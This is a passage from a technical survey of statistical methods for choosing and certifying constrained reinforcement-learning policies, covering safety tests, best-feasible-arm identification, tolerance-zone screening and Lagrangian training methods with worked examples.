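*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) addresses almost exactly the problem of choosing among saved policies. Its example is a warehouse robot that must work with unfamiliar robots. The method tests every candidate on logged episodes with Bonferroni's correction, then returns the passing policy with the highest estimated reward, or "No Solution" if none pass.

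They also reduce the noise from importance weighting by using part of the data to fit a model of the environment and the other robots. The model predicts each candidate's results, so the weights only have to correct its errors. A good model makes the estimate much less variable. Even if the model is wrong, the estimate stays unbiased as long as the old policies' action probabilities are known.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reviews extensions of Learn then Test. One replaces the expected cost with a quantile, such as the cost that 95% of episodes stay below. Another, Pareto testing, handles several objectives by looking for candidates that no other candidate beats on all of them.

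Other extensions use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the policy is infeasible, so a large e-value is evidence that the policy is feasible. The gambler's final sum in the betting game is an example. Multiplying the e-values from successive batches gives another e-value, which makes it easier to add episodes later. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) covers testing many hypotheses with e-values.

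Farzaneh and Simeone also cover a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected fraction of infeasible policies among those that pass. More policies can pass under this guarantee, but it is poorly suited to choosing just one. Suppose ten policies always pass and only the one with the highest reward is infeasible. The infeasible fraction is 10%, but an evaluator who picks the policy with the highest reward will always pick the infeasible one.

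### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues take a different approach, called conformal policy control. It builds a new policy between a known safe policy, π₀, and an optimised but untested one, π₁. The new policy takes each action with probability proportional to

min{π₁(action), β π₀(action)}.

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The method chooses β from the safe policy's episodes:

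1. Start with a β small enough to give the safe policy.
2. Reweight the safe policy's episodes to estimate the new policy's expected cost. Include one imaginary episode with the highest possible cost and weight, to allow for the next, unseen episode.
3. Raise β in small steps for as long as the estimate stays within the limit, and deploy the policy for the last β before the first failure.

The search runs from cautious to aggressive because the estimated cost may rise and fall as β increases, and taking the largest β that looks safe would bring back selection bias.

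In the running example, suppose the safe policy chooses A 20% of the time and the optimised one chooses it 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, the new policy chooses A half the time, so its expected cost equals the limit of 0.5. The method has to estimate the costs of A and B from, say, 100 episodes of the safe policy. If the safe policy chose A in 20 of them, the method stops at β = 0.476, and the new policy chooses A 49% of the time. With only 15 episodes of A, the new policy chooses A 57% of the time, and with 25 it chooses A 42% of the time.

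Averaged over all batches, the new policy's expected cost is about 0.49, which is within the limit of 0.5. Conformal policy control is designed to bound this average. But in 46% of batches, the policy it deploys has an expected cost above the limit. A high-probability test at δ = 0.05 would allow this in at most 5% of batches, but would require more cautious policies.

Under the guarantee on the average, cautious batches offset aggressive ones, much as errors cancel in a mixture. That may be acceptable to an organisation that repeats the procedure in hundreds of warehouses, but someone who deploys one policy for a year probably needs the high-probability guarantee.

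The theorem also has an error term. If costs lie between 0 and B and the limit is b, the expected cost is at most

b + max{b, B − b} × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one episode is replaced by another. The theorem assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute over several rounds, so the experiments used approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

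In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated design problem modelled on biology. Without the control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With the control, the infeasible share stayed near the chosen limit, and limits above 0.6 slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a separate test on medical questions, a related method that also controls the average kept more true statements than Learn then Test, which had to be more conservative.

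The method requires both policies to give every relevant action some probability. Policies from deep Q-learning, like those in the warehouse, normally pick one action in each situation, so they would first need some added randomness.

### Changed conditions

All these guarantees assume that deployment resembles the test. Suppose a warehouse policy has an expected cost of 0.41 on normal days and 0.81 on busy days. If 10% of the test episodes are busy days, the expected cost is 0.45, and the policy will probably pass a test with a few hundred episodes. If busy days later rise to 25%, the expected cost becomes 0.51 and the policy is infeasible, even though the test result was correct when 10% of days were busy.

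The evaluator can guard against this change by testing normal and busy days separately and requiring the policy to pass both tests. This policy would fail on busy days. A policy that meets the limit in each condition also meets it for any mixture of them. The δ needs no correction, because each condition acts as another constraint. These tests don't cover changes that nobody anticipated or changes that the policy causes. Chittepu and colleagues give the example of users who rephrase harmful requests to get past a language model's safeguards.

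Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring the system after deployment to detect such shifts and recalibrating when they occur. Monitoring can reveal a problem early, but it doesn't make the original test valid under the new conditions.

### Costs that are measured wrongly

A test bounds only the cost that the system records. If a robot's sensor misses a fifth of its collisions, a measured rate of 0.45 means a true rate of about 0.56. Running more test episodes would estimate the measured rate more precisely but would not correct for the missed collisions. If the sensor is known to miss at most a fifth of collisions, the evaluator can account for them by comparing the measured rate with 0.4 instead of the limit of 0.5.

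Learned cost models are harder to correct because their errors depend on the policy. Training favours responses that the cost model scores low, including harmful ones that it scores too low. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the same cost model scores the responses.

People can label a random sample of the test responses to measure the bias in the model's scores. Prediction-powered inference averages the model's scores over all the responses, then adds the average human-minus-model difference on the labelled ones. Farzaneh and Simeone cover this method for cases with few reliable labels. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 200 labels estimate the correction with a standard error of 0.014. The human labels have to measure the right thing, and the upper bound has to include the uncertainty in the correction.

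Some harms are not covered by any constraint. Thomas and colleagues (2019) state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. A warehouse policy could pass tests on all four of its constraints and still block a fire exit with containers, because none of them concerns exits.

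## How should a limited number of episodes be divided among candidates?

The simplest evaluation runs every saved policy for the same number of episodes, which uses much of the budget on policies that nobody would deploy. An evaluator who only wants the best feasible policy can drop a candidate once it is clearly infeasible, or once it clearly earns less than another candidate known to be feasible.

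Suppose there are 100 candidates, a budget of 10,000 episodes and a cost standard deviation of 0.3. Equal shares give each candidate 100 episodes and a standard error of 0.030. If 20 episodes each are enough to drop 80 candidates, the other 20 can have 420 episodes each in total, and their standard error falls to 0.015.

### What it takes to rule a candidate out

Best-arm identification is the search for the best of several uncertain options, named after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. Cai and Kandasamy (2025) add constraints that the experimenter tests separately in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*. In drug discovery, for example, potency, solubility and toxicity each need their own experiment. At every step, the experimenter picks one candidate and measures either its reward or one of its constraint costs. The aim is to identify the best feasible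 candidate with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few measurements as possible.

Two quantities describe how hard each candidate is to deal with. The first, θ, is the difficulty of settling whether it is feasible:

- For an infeasible candidate, θ is 1/(largest excess over a limit)², because one broken limit is enough.
- For a feasible candidate, θ is the sum of 1/(distance below the limit)² over all constraints, because every limit needs checking.

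The second, φ, is the difficulty of telling which candidate earns more. For a candidate that earns less than the best feasible one, φ is 1/(difference in reward)². For the best feasible candidate, φ uses the difference in reward from the feasible runner-up, and is zero if there is no runner-up. For an infeasible candidate that earns more than the best feasible one, φ is infinite because comparing rewards can't rule it out.

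The best feasible candidate has complexity θ + φ, because the experimenter has to establish both that it is feasible and that it is the best of the feasible candidates. A feasible but worse candidate has complexity φ. An infeasible candidate has complexity equal to the smaller of θ and φ. Cai and Kandasamy call the total H, which is unrelated to the episode length H used earlier.

The table works this out for four policies and one cost with a limit of 0.5.

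| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | θ | φ | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 25 | infinite | 25 |
| 2 (best feasible) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The total is about 331. Checking the feasibility of all four policies before comparing rewards would raise the total to about 3,200, mostly because policy 4 is so close to the limit. Finding the highest reward first would raise it to about 5,200, because policies 1 and 2 earn almost the same reward.

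### The lower bound

If measurements are normal with variance 1, any method that is right with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem of this kind needs on average at least

2H ln(1/(2.4δ))

measurements. For the four policies and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,400. With a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the figure shrinks by a factor of 0.09, to about 126.

The proof compares the real problem with imaginary ones that have a different right answer.

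1. Take policy 1 and imagine a second problem in which its cost is just under 0.5 and everything else is the same. Policy 1 would then be the right answer.
2. A method that is usually right in both problems has to tell them apart. The evidence it needs is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)).
3. Each measurement of policy 1's cost provides evidence of (0.2)²/2 on average, where 0.2 is the distance the cost moved. Other measurements provide none. So policy 1 needs at least 2 × 25 × ln(1/(2.4δ)) measurements.
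4. To make policy 4 the right answer, both its cost and its reward have to change. Measurements of either one provide evidence, so the method can use the more informative kind.
5. Policy 2 can stop being the right answer in two separate ways, through its cost or through its reward. Evidence about one doesn't help with the other, which is why θ and φ add up.

### The algorithm

The experimenter doesn't know θ or φ in advance, so Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm has to find the cheaper way to eliminate each candidate as it goes. It keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on every reward and cost. It also keeps a focus set, which contains the remaining candidates whose reward could still be the highest. After measuring everything once, it repeats these steps:

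1. In the focus set, pick the candidate with the highest average reward, and from the rest the one with the highest upper bound on reward. Measure the reward of both.
2. If either is not yet known to be feasible, measure one of its unsettled costs, favouring the cost most likely to be over its limit.
3. Drop a candidate if the lower bound on any of its costs is over the limit. Mark it as feasible once the upper bounds on all its costs are below their limits.
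4. Drop any candidate whose upper bound on reward is below the lower bound of a candidate marked as feasible.
5. Update the focus set. If it contains a single candidate, stop if that candidate is marked as feasible, and otherwise keep testing its costs.

If no candidates remain, the algorithm reports that none is feasible. A policy that leaves the focus set is still a candidate. One with a modest reward stays out of the set while the algorithm tests those with higher rewards, and returns if they all turn out to be infeasible.

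As δ approaches zero, the expected number of measurements matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. However, the upper bound has constant factors of 32 and 292 where the lower bound has 2, so the experiments are a better guide to practical performance.

Cai and Kandasamy compared five methods on problems with five candidates, three constraints and δ = 0.1. The table shows how many measurements each method took relative to their algorithm, averaged over ten runs.

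| Problem | Feasibility first | Reward first | Everything together | Simple elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest-reward candidate is feasible | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| All candidates are feasible | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| Mixed | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

All the methods found the right candidate. The new algorithm was clearly best on the mixed problem. Cai and Kandasamy describe it as only slightly worse than the specialized methods on the other two, but on the first problem it needed 1.7 times as many measurements as the method that checks feasibility first. An evaluator who knows that most high-reward policies are infeasible might reasonably use that simpler method.

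### One episode reveals everything

In reinforcement learning, a single episode gives the reward and all the costs, so separate measurements are a poor model of it. Katz-Samuels and Scott (2019) had already studied the single-episode version of the problem in *Top Feasible Arm Identification*. Their lower bound has a similar form, but the best candidate contributes the larger of its two difficulties instead of their sum, because the same episodes help settle both. For the four policies, the total falls from 331 to 231.

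Extra constraints also add much less difficulty when costs are measured jointly. If a feasible policy has four independent costs, each 0.05 below its limit, θ is 4 × 400 = 1,600 with separate measurements but 400 with joint ones, because only the nearest limit matters. Multiple violations lower the joint difficulty, so a policy that breaks two limits by 0.1 each has a joint difficulty of 50, compared with 100 for either violation alone.

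The TF-LUCB algorithm runs the current leader and its closest challenger in each round, and stops once the leader is known to be feasible and better than every remaining candidate. It also reports whether each rejected candidate was infeasible or had low reward. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to 4.5 times fewer samples than finding all the feasible candidates first.

The "everything together" method in the table above is a version of TF-LUCB. Cai and Kandasamy counted each of its samples as four measurements, one for the reward and three for the costs. In reinforcement learning, one episode gives all four, so its figures would be 0.44, 0.50 and 0.70. That comparison is unfair to the new algorithm, which could also be adapted to use everything in each episode. Still, most of the new algorithm's published advantage over TF-LUCB comes from measuring the reward and costs separately,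 which has no benefit when every episode gives them all.

### Policies near the limit

All these difficulties grow as 1/gap², as does the number of episodes a safety test needs. If a policy's cost is exactly at the limit, no number of episodes is enough. Both papers exclude that case in their main results.

This affects the best feasible candidate most, because there is no substitute for checking its costs. In Cai and Kandasamy's drug example, based on a trial of an arthritis treatment, the candidates are four doses and a placebo. The limits are 50% for any adverse event and 25% for infections. Only the 150 mg dose is feasible, with rates of 46.5% and 20.9%. Its θ is about 1,411 out of a total complexity of about 1,728, so more than four fifths of the difficulty is in confirming that this dose is feasible.

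Constrained training can make this worse by pushing policies' costs towards the limits. The best feasible policy may have a cost just below a limit, while an infeasible rival with slightly more reward has a cost just above it. Comparing their rewards can't show whether either policy is feasible. Candidate lists like the running example are much easier, since the costs of policies A and B are both 0.5 away from the limit.

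### Tolerance zones

The usual solution comes from ranking and selection, the branch of simulation research that deals with picking the best of a finite number of simulated systems. The evaluator chooses a tolerance ε and stops trying to settle cases closer to the limit than that. Zhou, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems*, sort candidates into three groups:

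- Desirable candidates have every cost at least ε below its limit.
- Unacceptable candidates have some cost at least ε above its limit.
- All others are acceptable, and either decision about them counts as correct.

With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure passes every desirable candidate and rejects every unacceptable one. It may still pass a policy that is over the limit by less than ε. If the limit is hard, the evaluator can run the procedure with a limit of b − ε instead of b. Every policy with a cost above b is then unacceptable, but the procedure may reject feasible policies with costs between b − 2ε and b.

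The baseline in their paper is a 2010 procedure by Batur and Kim, which works as follows for one cost:

1. Run a first batch of episodes, say 20, and compute the sample variance S².
2. Keep a running total of each episode's cost minus the limit.
3. After r episodes, compare the total with the boundary h²S²/(2ε) − εr/2. Reject the policy if the total is at or above the boundary, and pass it if the total is at or below minus the boundary. Otherwise run another episode.

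The number h depends on the confidence level, the size of the first batch and the numbers of policies and constraints. The two boundaries meet at r = h²S²/ε², so the check always ends by that number of episodes. For 100 policies, one constraint, 95% confidence, S = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, h² is about 20.3 and the maximum is about 730 episodes per policy. Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the maximum. By the approximation in Zhou and colleagues' paper, a policy takes about 56 episodes on average if its cost is 0.3 from the limit, and about 240 if its cost is 0.05 from the limit.

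The procedure assumes normally distributed costs. For yes-or-no costs, Kim and colleagues define the tolerance by an odds ratio, which avoids estimating a variance. With a ratio of 1.2, a violation rate becomes unacceptable at 0.545 if the limit is 0.5, and at 0.118 if the limit is 0.1. The tolerance is therefore narrower for rare events, where a fixed ε of 0.05 could exceed the limit itself.

### Relaxing the tolerance

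The fixed-tolerance check is slow for policies far from the limit because its boundaries are designed for a gap of exactly ε. Zhou and colleagues speed it up with two extra checks at a larger tolerance. With a limit of 0.5 and ε = 0.05, doubling the tolerance to 0.10 gives one check with a limit of 0.45 and another with a limit of 0.55. If the two extra checks give the same result, that result is final. Otherwise, the original check's result is final.

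This keeps the original guarantee. A policy must pass both checks to be accepted, and one with a cost of 0.55 or more rarely passes the check at 0.45 because its cost is unacceptable there. By the same reasoning, policies with a cost of 0.45 or less are rarely rejected. For the example policy 0.3 from the limit, the average number of episodes falls from about 56 to 35. The allowed error is split among more checks, so a policy that needs the original check may take up to 15% longer.

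A second version uses some initial episodes to estimate each policy's distance from the limit and sets the larger tolerance based on that estimate. It excludes those episodes from the check, since a boundary chosen from the same data would no longer be valid.

Zhou and colleagues tested these procedures on 99 simulated systems with four constraints, a standard deviation of 1 and a tolerance of 0.02. The systems' mean costs were evenly spaced on either side of the limits, and each system started with 20 observations. The table gives the average total number of observations.

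| Procedure | Costs 0.5 apart | Costs 0.02 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Batur and Kim | 15,378 | 328,495 |
| Tolerance doubled | 8,824 | 223,273 |
| Tolerance tripled | 6,092 | 199,134 |
| Tolerance estimated | 2,917 | 221,806 |

The fivefold saving in the first column is probably too optimistic for saved policies, because most systems in that column are several standard deviations from the limit. The second column, where the savings are between 32% and 39%, is closer to what constrained training produces. For policies with a cost standard deviation of 0.3, it corresponds to costs within about 0.2 of the limit. All the procedures made correct decisions in at least 99.9% of runs, against a target of 95%, so they use more observations than the target requires.

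These procedures determine only which policies are feasible. The older approach to finding the best feasible policy is to screen out the infeasible ones and then compare the rest. Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, note that this approach splits the allowed error between the two stages. It also uses episodes to check the feasibility of policies like policy 4, which could have been ruled out sooner on reward.

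### Dividing a fixed budget

Methods with a confidence target keep sampling until there is enough evidence, but many evaluators have a fixed number of episodes. The goal is then to divide those episodes among the candidates so that the chance of a wrong choice is as small as possible. Simulation researchers call this problem optimal computing budget allocation.

Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study a version of this problem in which every sample reveals both reward and cost. They prove how fast the error probability can fall as the budget grows, and give an algorithm that achieves this rate. If rewards and costs are equally noisy, their formula gives about 46% of the episodes to each of policies 2 and 3, 6% to policy 1 and 1.5% to policy 4. For large budgets, an equal split needs about 1.85 times as many episodes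 as this one to reach the same error probability. If the candidates were policies 2 and 3 and 98 policies like policy 1, an equal split would need seven times as many episodes as the formula's split.

The ideal shares depend on the true rewards and costs, so a practical method has to learn them. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) does this with an algorithm that drops one candidate per round. The algorithm divides its samples to guard against three errors: rejecting the best candidate as infeasible, preferring a worse feasible candidate, and accepting an infeasible candidate with a higher reward. Some samples go equally to everything. Others go to the measure with the smallest value of √n × |average − limit|, where n is its number of samples so far, because it is the one for which it is least certain whether the limit is met.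 A reserve goes to candidates that currently look infeasible, in case their earlier samples were unlucky.

The error bound weights all three errors equally. When the limit is hard, accepting an infeasible policy is much worse than missing the best feasible one, and the reserve gives infeasible policies extra chances to look feasible. An evaluator with a hard limit would probably want a smaller reserve or a margin below the limit.

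Changing the allocation after every episode is also awkward when hundreds of simulations run in parallel. A practical compromise is to run the episodes in two or three batches and screen the candidates after each batch. Zhao and Eckman's screening rule keeps every candidate that could be the best feasible one under some set of true values consistent with the data. With separate confidence bounds for each reward and cost, the rule drops a policy only if the bounds show that it is infeasible or that it is worse than a policy they show to be feasible.

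### Common random numbers

Running every policy on the same random seeds, which simulation researchers call common random numbers, helps when comparing two policies' rewards because much of the shared randomness cancels in the difference. If the rewards have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference in one pair of episodes is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs a tenth as many episodes as with separate seeds.

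Sharing random seeds across policies does little for a feasibility check, which compares each policy with a fixed number, so there is no shared noise to cancel. Shared seeds do lower the chance of at least one false pass, as described earlier, but procedures based on the union bound don't take advantage of this. Kim and colleagues report that common random numbers are generally not recommended for feasibility checks alone, but allow them because the same simulations are often also used to compare systems.

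Unequal allocation also limits the benefit of sharing seeds, because a policy run for 400 episodes and another run for 40 can have at most 40 seeds in common. It therefore makes sense to run all the policies still in contention on the same new seeds in each batch.

### Checking after every episode

As explained earlier, an evaluator who stops when the results look good needs bounds that hold at every sample size at once. Cai and Kandasamy use this margin:

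√(2 ln(4n⁴/δ) / n).

This margin applies to measurements with a standard deviation of 1 or, more generally, with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. By Hoeffding's argument, the chance that the estimate is off by more than the margin at a particular n is at most δ/(2n⁴). These chances add up to about 0.54δ over all n, so the total stays below δ however long the evaluator continues. To cover all K candidates and N constraints, the evaluator divides δ by K(N + 1).

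For costs between 0 and 1 the margin is half as large. At n = 100 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.34, compared with 0.14 for a two-sided Hoeffding bound at a fixed sample size. Katz-Samuels and Scott use a tighter formula in which the dependence on n inside the logarithm is much weaker:

σ √((2 ln(1/δ) + 6 ln ln(1/δ) + 3 ln ln(en)) / n).

With σ = 0.5, the usual value for such costs, this gives 0.21. At 10,000 episodes the three margins are 0.045, 0.022 and 0.014, where 0.022 comes from the tighter formula. The choice of bound therefore greatly affects the number of episodes needed, and the betting-based confidence sequences described earlier could reduce it further when costs vary little.

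The evaluator can avoid most of this drawback by reserving some new episodes for a final safety test. That test is valid however the candidate is chosen, so the evaluator can divide the earlier episodes by rough rules, such as dropping any policy whose estimated constraint cost is three standard errors over the limit.

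## How often are the single policies produced by training feasible?

Every selection rule and test so far needs at least one feasible policy on the list. The guarantee for the training loop doesn't ensure that there is one, so only experiments can show how often training produces one.

### The warehouse experiment

Sengupta and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator that models container flows and station queues but leaves out physical details. A simulated day has 1,440 decision steps. At each step, the policy either skips one container slot or sends that slot's container to a human or robot station to be emptied or filled. An episode lasts ten days, and each round of training uses 30 episodes.

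In some rounds, the single policy met all four constraints. To see how often this happens, the researchers repeated training with 20 random seeds and plotted the running count of feasible policies for the best, average and worst cases. The paper reports that feasible policies arise consistently, but its text doesn't give counts or state how many evaluation episodes support each "feasible" label. The 20 episodes per policy mentioned earlier were used to choose a policy by its average return, and the paper doesn't connect them with these labels.

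The number of episodes matters because every infeasible policy that looks feasible adds to the running count. If every policy in a 100-round run exceeded one limit by 0.75 standard errors, about 23 of them would still look feasible.

The paper compares one feasible policy with two baselines. Negative numbers in the last four rows are violations.

| | Feasible policy | Random actions | Trained without constraints |
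|---|---|---|---|
| Containers emptied per hour | 20.5 | 9.2 | 61.8 |
| Slack, large containers | 363 | 359 | 371 |
| Slack, container balance | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Slack, human workload | 83 | −33 | −563 |
| Slack, robot workload | 258 | 571 | 744 |

The feasible policy empties more than twice as many containers as random actions, but only a third as many as the unconstrained policy. It also leaves part of the human workload allowance unused. If these figures were exact expected values, running the unconstrained policy in 13% of episodes and the feasible policy in the rest would meet all four limits and empty about 25.8 containers per hour, 26% more than the feasible policy alone.

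The table has no standard deviations, so the strength of the evidence is unclear. With 20 episodes, for example, Student's bound would confirm that the human workload limit is met only if the standard deviation per episode were below about 215.

Sengupta and colleagues don't test the selection rule from their appendix. They describe the policy in the table as a representative feasible one, not the one with the highest estimated score.

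Their figures show a practical problem with that rule. The positive-part Lagrangian penalizes only the largest violation, but the constraints have different units. In the table's units, the workload violation is so large that the feasible policy outscores the unconstrained one at any multiplier above 0.073. A policy that earned the same reward as the unconstrained one but violated only the balance constraint, by 0.37, would outscore the feasible policy until the multiplier reached about 112. The evaluator therefore has to put the constraints on a common scale before taking the largest violation.

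### Feasible on average over ten seeds

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures. The March 2026 revision covers eight simulated tasks from the widely used Safety Gymnasium set. In four, a robot has to navigate without touching certain areas or objects, and in the other four, a simulated body has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit.

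They compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value chosen from earlier runs, the ordinary update described at the start, and a modified update called PID. Testing these at two cost limits per task gave 48 results, each from ten seeds. They trained the policies with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes a randomised policy in small steps.

Spoor and colleagues averaged costs over the last 5% of training instead of evaluating saved policies separately, and they counted a result as feasible if this average was within the limit. Training ran for 35 million steps, with a new policy every 20,000 steps, so each result averages the costs of roughly 88 policies. A run can therefore count as feasible even if its late policies alternate between exceeding the limit and staying below it, because the low costs offset the high ones.

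On the Button navigation task, with a cost limit of 25, the PID update had an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39 across 10 seeds. The standard error is 8.39/√10, or 2.65, so the average is 0.06 standard errors below the limit. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound from Student's t-distribution is 29.7. Spoor and colleagues mark this result as the best feasible one for this task and limit.

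At least one of the ten seeds must have exceeded the limit. If ten costs all lie between 0 and 25 and average 24.85, their standard deviation can't be more than

√((10/9) × 24.85 × (25 − 24.85)) = 2.0.

The actual value was four times as large. If costs vary normally between seeds, about 49% of seeds would exceed the limit.

The table applies the same two calculations to all 48 results.

| Multiplier | Results | Average within limit | 95% upper bound also within limit | Average within limit, but at least one seed over it |
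|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 16 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| PID update | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 30 results with a feasible average, only 14 have an upper bound within the limit. The last column is a minimum, because some seeds can exceed the limit even when the standard deviation is small enough that all of them could be within it.

The ordinary update does best on averages and worst on upper bounds because it steers the cost towards the limit. Fixed multipliers often used less than half the cost limit. On the Walker2d task, with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 3 and a return of 2,669, compared with 22.6 and 3,128 for the ordinary update.

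Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that a method that satisfies the constraint on average can still produce individual runs that violate it, and ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits. In an earlier version of their paper, they also raise the possibility of deploying the best policy found during training instead of the last one. Choosing that policy by its training measurements would bring back selection bias.

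*Saute RL* (2022), a paper on a method that adds safety information to the state, also compares methods using training data instead of separate evaluations of saved policies. It reports cost quantiles as well as averages, and the two can rank methods differently. On the Car Goal task, the PID method had a lower average cost than a standard Lagrangian method (13.7 compared with 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 compared with 64).

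### Steadier multipliers

The ordinary multiplier update, which engineers call integral control, adds up past violations, so the multiplier stays high for some time after the cost has fallen. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds two terms, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds when the cost is rising. These damp the oscillation and reduce overshoot.

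Spoor and colleagues found that PID needs careful tuning and doesn't consistently beat the ordinary update. But they tested only one setting, with the term that responds to rising costs switched off, so their results may understate what the full method can do.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID with a more elaborate controller that includes both older updates as special cases. They report reducing the number of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. These are best-case improvements over other methods, and they don't give the probability that a final policy is feasible.

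No controller can solve the running example while the learner returns only A or B, so the learner itself has to change.

### How regularisation stops the oscillation

Regularisation adds a term to the score that favours less extreme answers. In their October 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues add the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions, weighted by a small τ. With this term, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, which changes gradually as the multiplier changes.

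In the running example, the best policy now takes A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, p is 0.73 at λ = 0.9, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.27 at λ = 1.1. Without the entropy term, it would jump from 1 to 0 as λ passed 1. With the same starting multiplier of 0 and step size of 0.6 as before, the policies in rounds four to eight take A 75%, 40%, 55%, 48% and 51% of the time. By the tenth round, the policy is within half a percentage point of taking A 50% of the time, a policy that ordinary training never saves.

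The largest usable step size depends on the regularisation. Near λ = 1, a small rise in the multiplier lowers p by 1/(4τ) times that rise, so the process settles only if the step size is below 8τ. With τ = 0.01 the limit is 0.08, so a step size of 0.6 would make the process oscillate again. A larger τ allows larger steps, but in problems with more actions it also makes poor actions more likely, which lowers reward.

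Lu and colleagues also regularise the multiplier, pulling it towards zero by a factor μ in each update:

new λ = (1 − ημ)λ + η(cost − limit).

This speeds up convergence, but the update settles where the cost exceeds the limit by μλ. With μ = 0.01, the policy in the running example settles about 0.01 over its limit. In their two-action test, the best policy takes the rewarding action 30% of the time. With both regularisation weights set to 0.01, the process converges to a policy that takes it about 31% of the time.

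### The augmented Lagrangian

The same group had proposed another remedy in May. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, combine a multiplier with a squared penalty. For one constraint, the learner maximises

R(π) − (β/2) [C(π) − b + λ/β]₊²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A squared penalty alone leaves the best policy somewhat over the limit, but the multiplier gradually corrects this.

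The penalty per unit of cost is now λ + β(C(π) − b), or zero if that is negative, so it depends on the policy's own cost. In the running example with λ = 1, the penalty is above 1 if the policy takes A more than half the time, which favours B, and below 1 if it takes A less than half the time, which favours A. The coin flip is therefore the only optimal policy, whereas under the ordinary Lagrangian every policy ties at λ = 1.

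With β = 10 and a starting multiplier of 0, the successive best policies take A 60%, 55%, 52.5% and 51.25% of the time. The excess over 50% halves each round, but every policy in the sequence is slightly infeasible.

An ordinary algorithm can't maximise this score in one run because the weight on the constraint cost changes with the policy. Lu and colleagues instead improve a randomised policy in small steps and recalculate the weight at each step. In practice, they have to estimate the current cost to do this, so errors in the estimate affect the learner as well as the multiplier.

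They tested two versions with neural networks on three Safety Gymnasium speed tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, and ran each version with five seeds. They judge that one version satisfies the constraint most consistently. Its average costs were 2.7, 0.7 and 6.1 below the limit, and its worst results were 7.2 over, 1.9 over and 2.7 below. PPO with the ordinary multiplier update had average costs 5.0, 7.7 and 6.6 below the limit, and its worst results were 2.3 below, 3.2 below and 7.7 over. These figures don't show a clear advantage for the new method, although it has a theoretical guarantee that the older one lacks.

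### What the guarantees require

Both papers prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself has nearly the best reward and nearly meets the limits. The table shows how the number of policy-gradient calculations (steps that improve the policy) depends on the required accuracy ε. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Calculations needed | Increase when ε is halved |
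|---|---|---|
| October, each round solved accurately, entropy only | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| October, each round solved accurately, both regularisers | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| October, one policy step per round, both regularisers | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, with an accurate starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| May, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |

One policy step per round can be enough because the multiplier moves only slightly between rounds. The best policy therefore changes little, and a single step from the previous policy stays close to the best one. Taking K steps per round from an accurate starting policy changes the exponent to 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for two steps and about 2.4 for three.

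These rates apply to problems small enough to store a separate action probability for every state. The October results require some policy to be strictly within every limit. The May result also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, which is unrealistic for a warehouse that begins each episode in a normal condition. Both papers discount future rewards and costs over an endless run instead of adding them over an episode. The October paper lists the rate from *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* for fixed-length episodes as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε takes about 1,000 times as many calculations.

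The main October theorems also assume exact values for each policy's reward and costs. An appendix allows for estimation errors, but the rates in the table count calculations, not the episodes needed to make those calculations accurate.

Larger problems need policies built from a limited set of features. For one standard type of policy, the May result holds only if the error caused by the features is at most about ε¹⁶, while the October paper relaxes this limit to ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the limit rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Neither theorem covers general neural networks.

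The October experiments use only small problems, including grid worlds with 21 and 25 states. The new method converged faster than five earlier methods and did not oscillate. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks for future work.

### Keeping every round's policy safe

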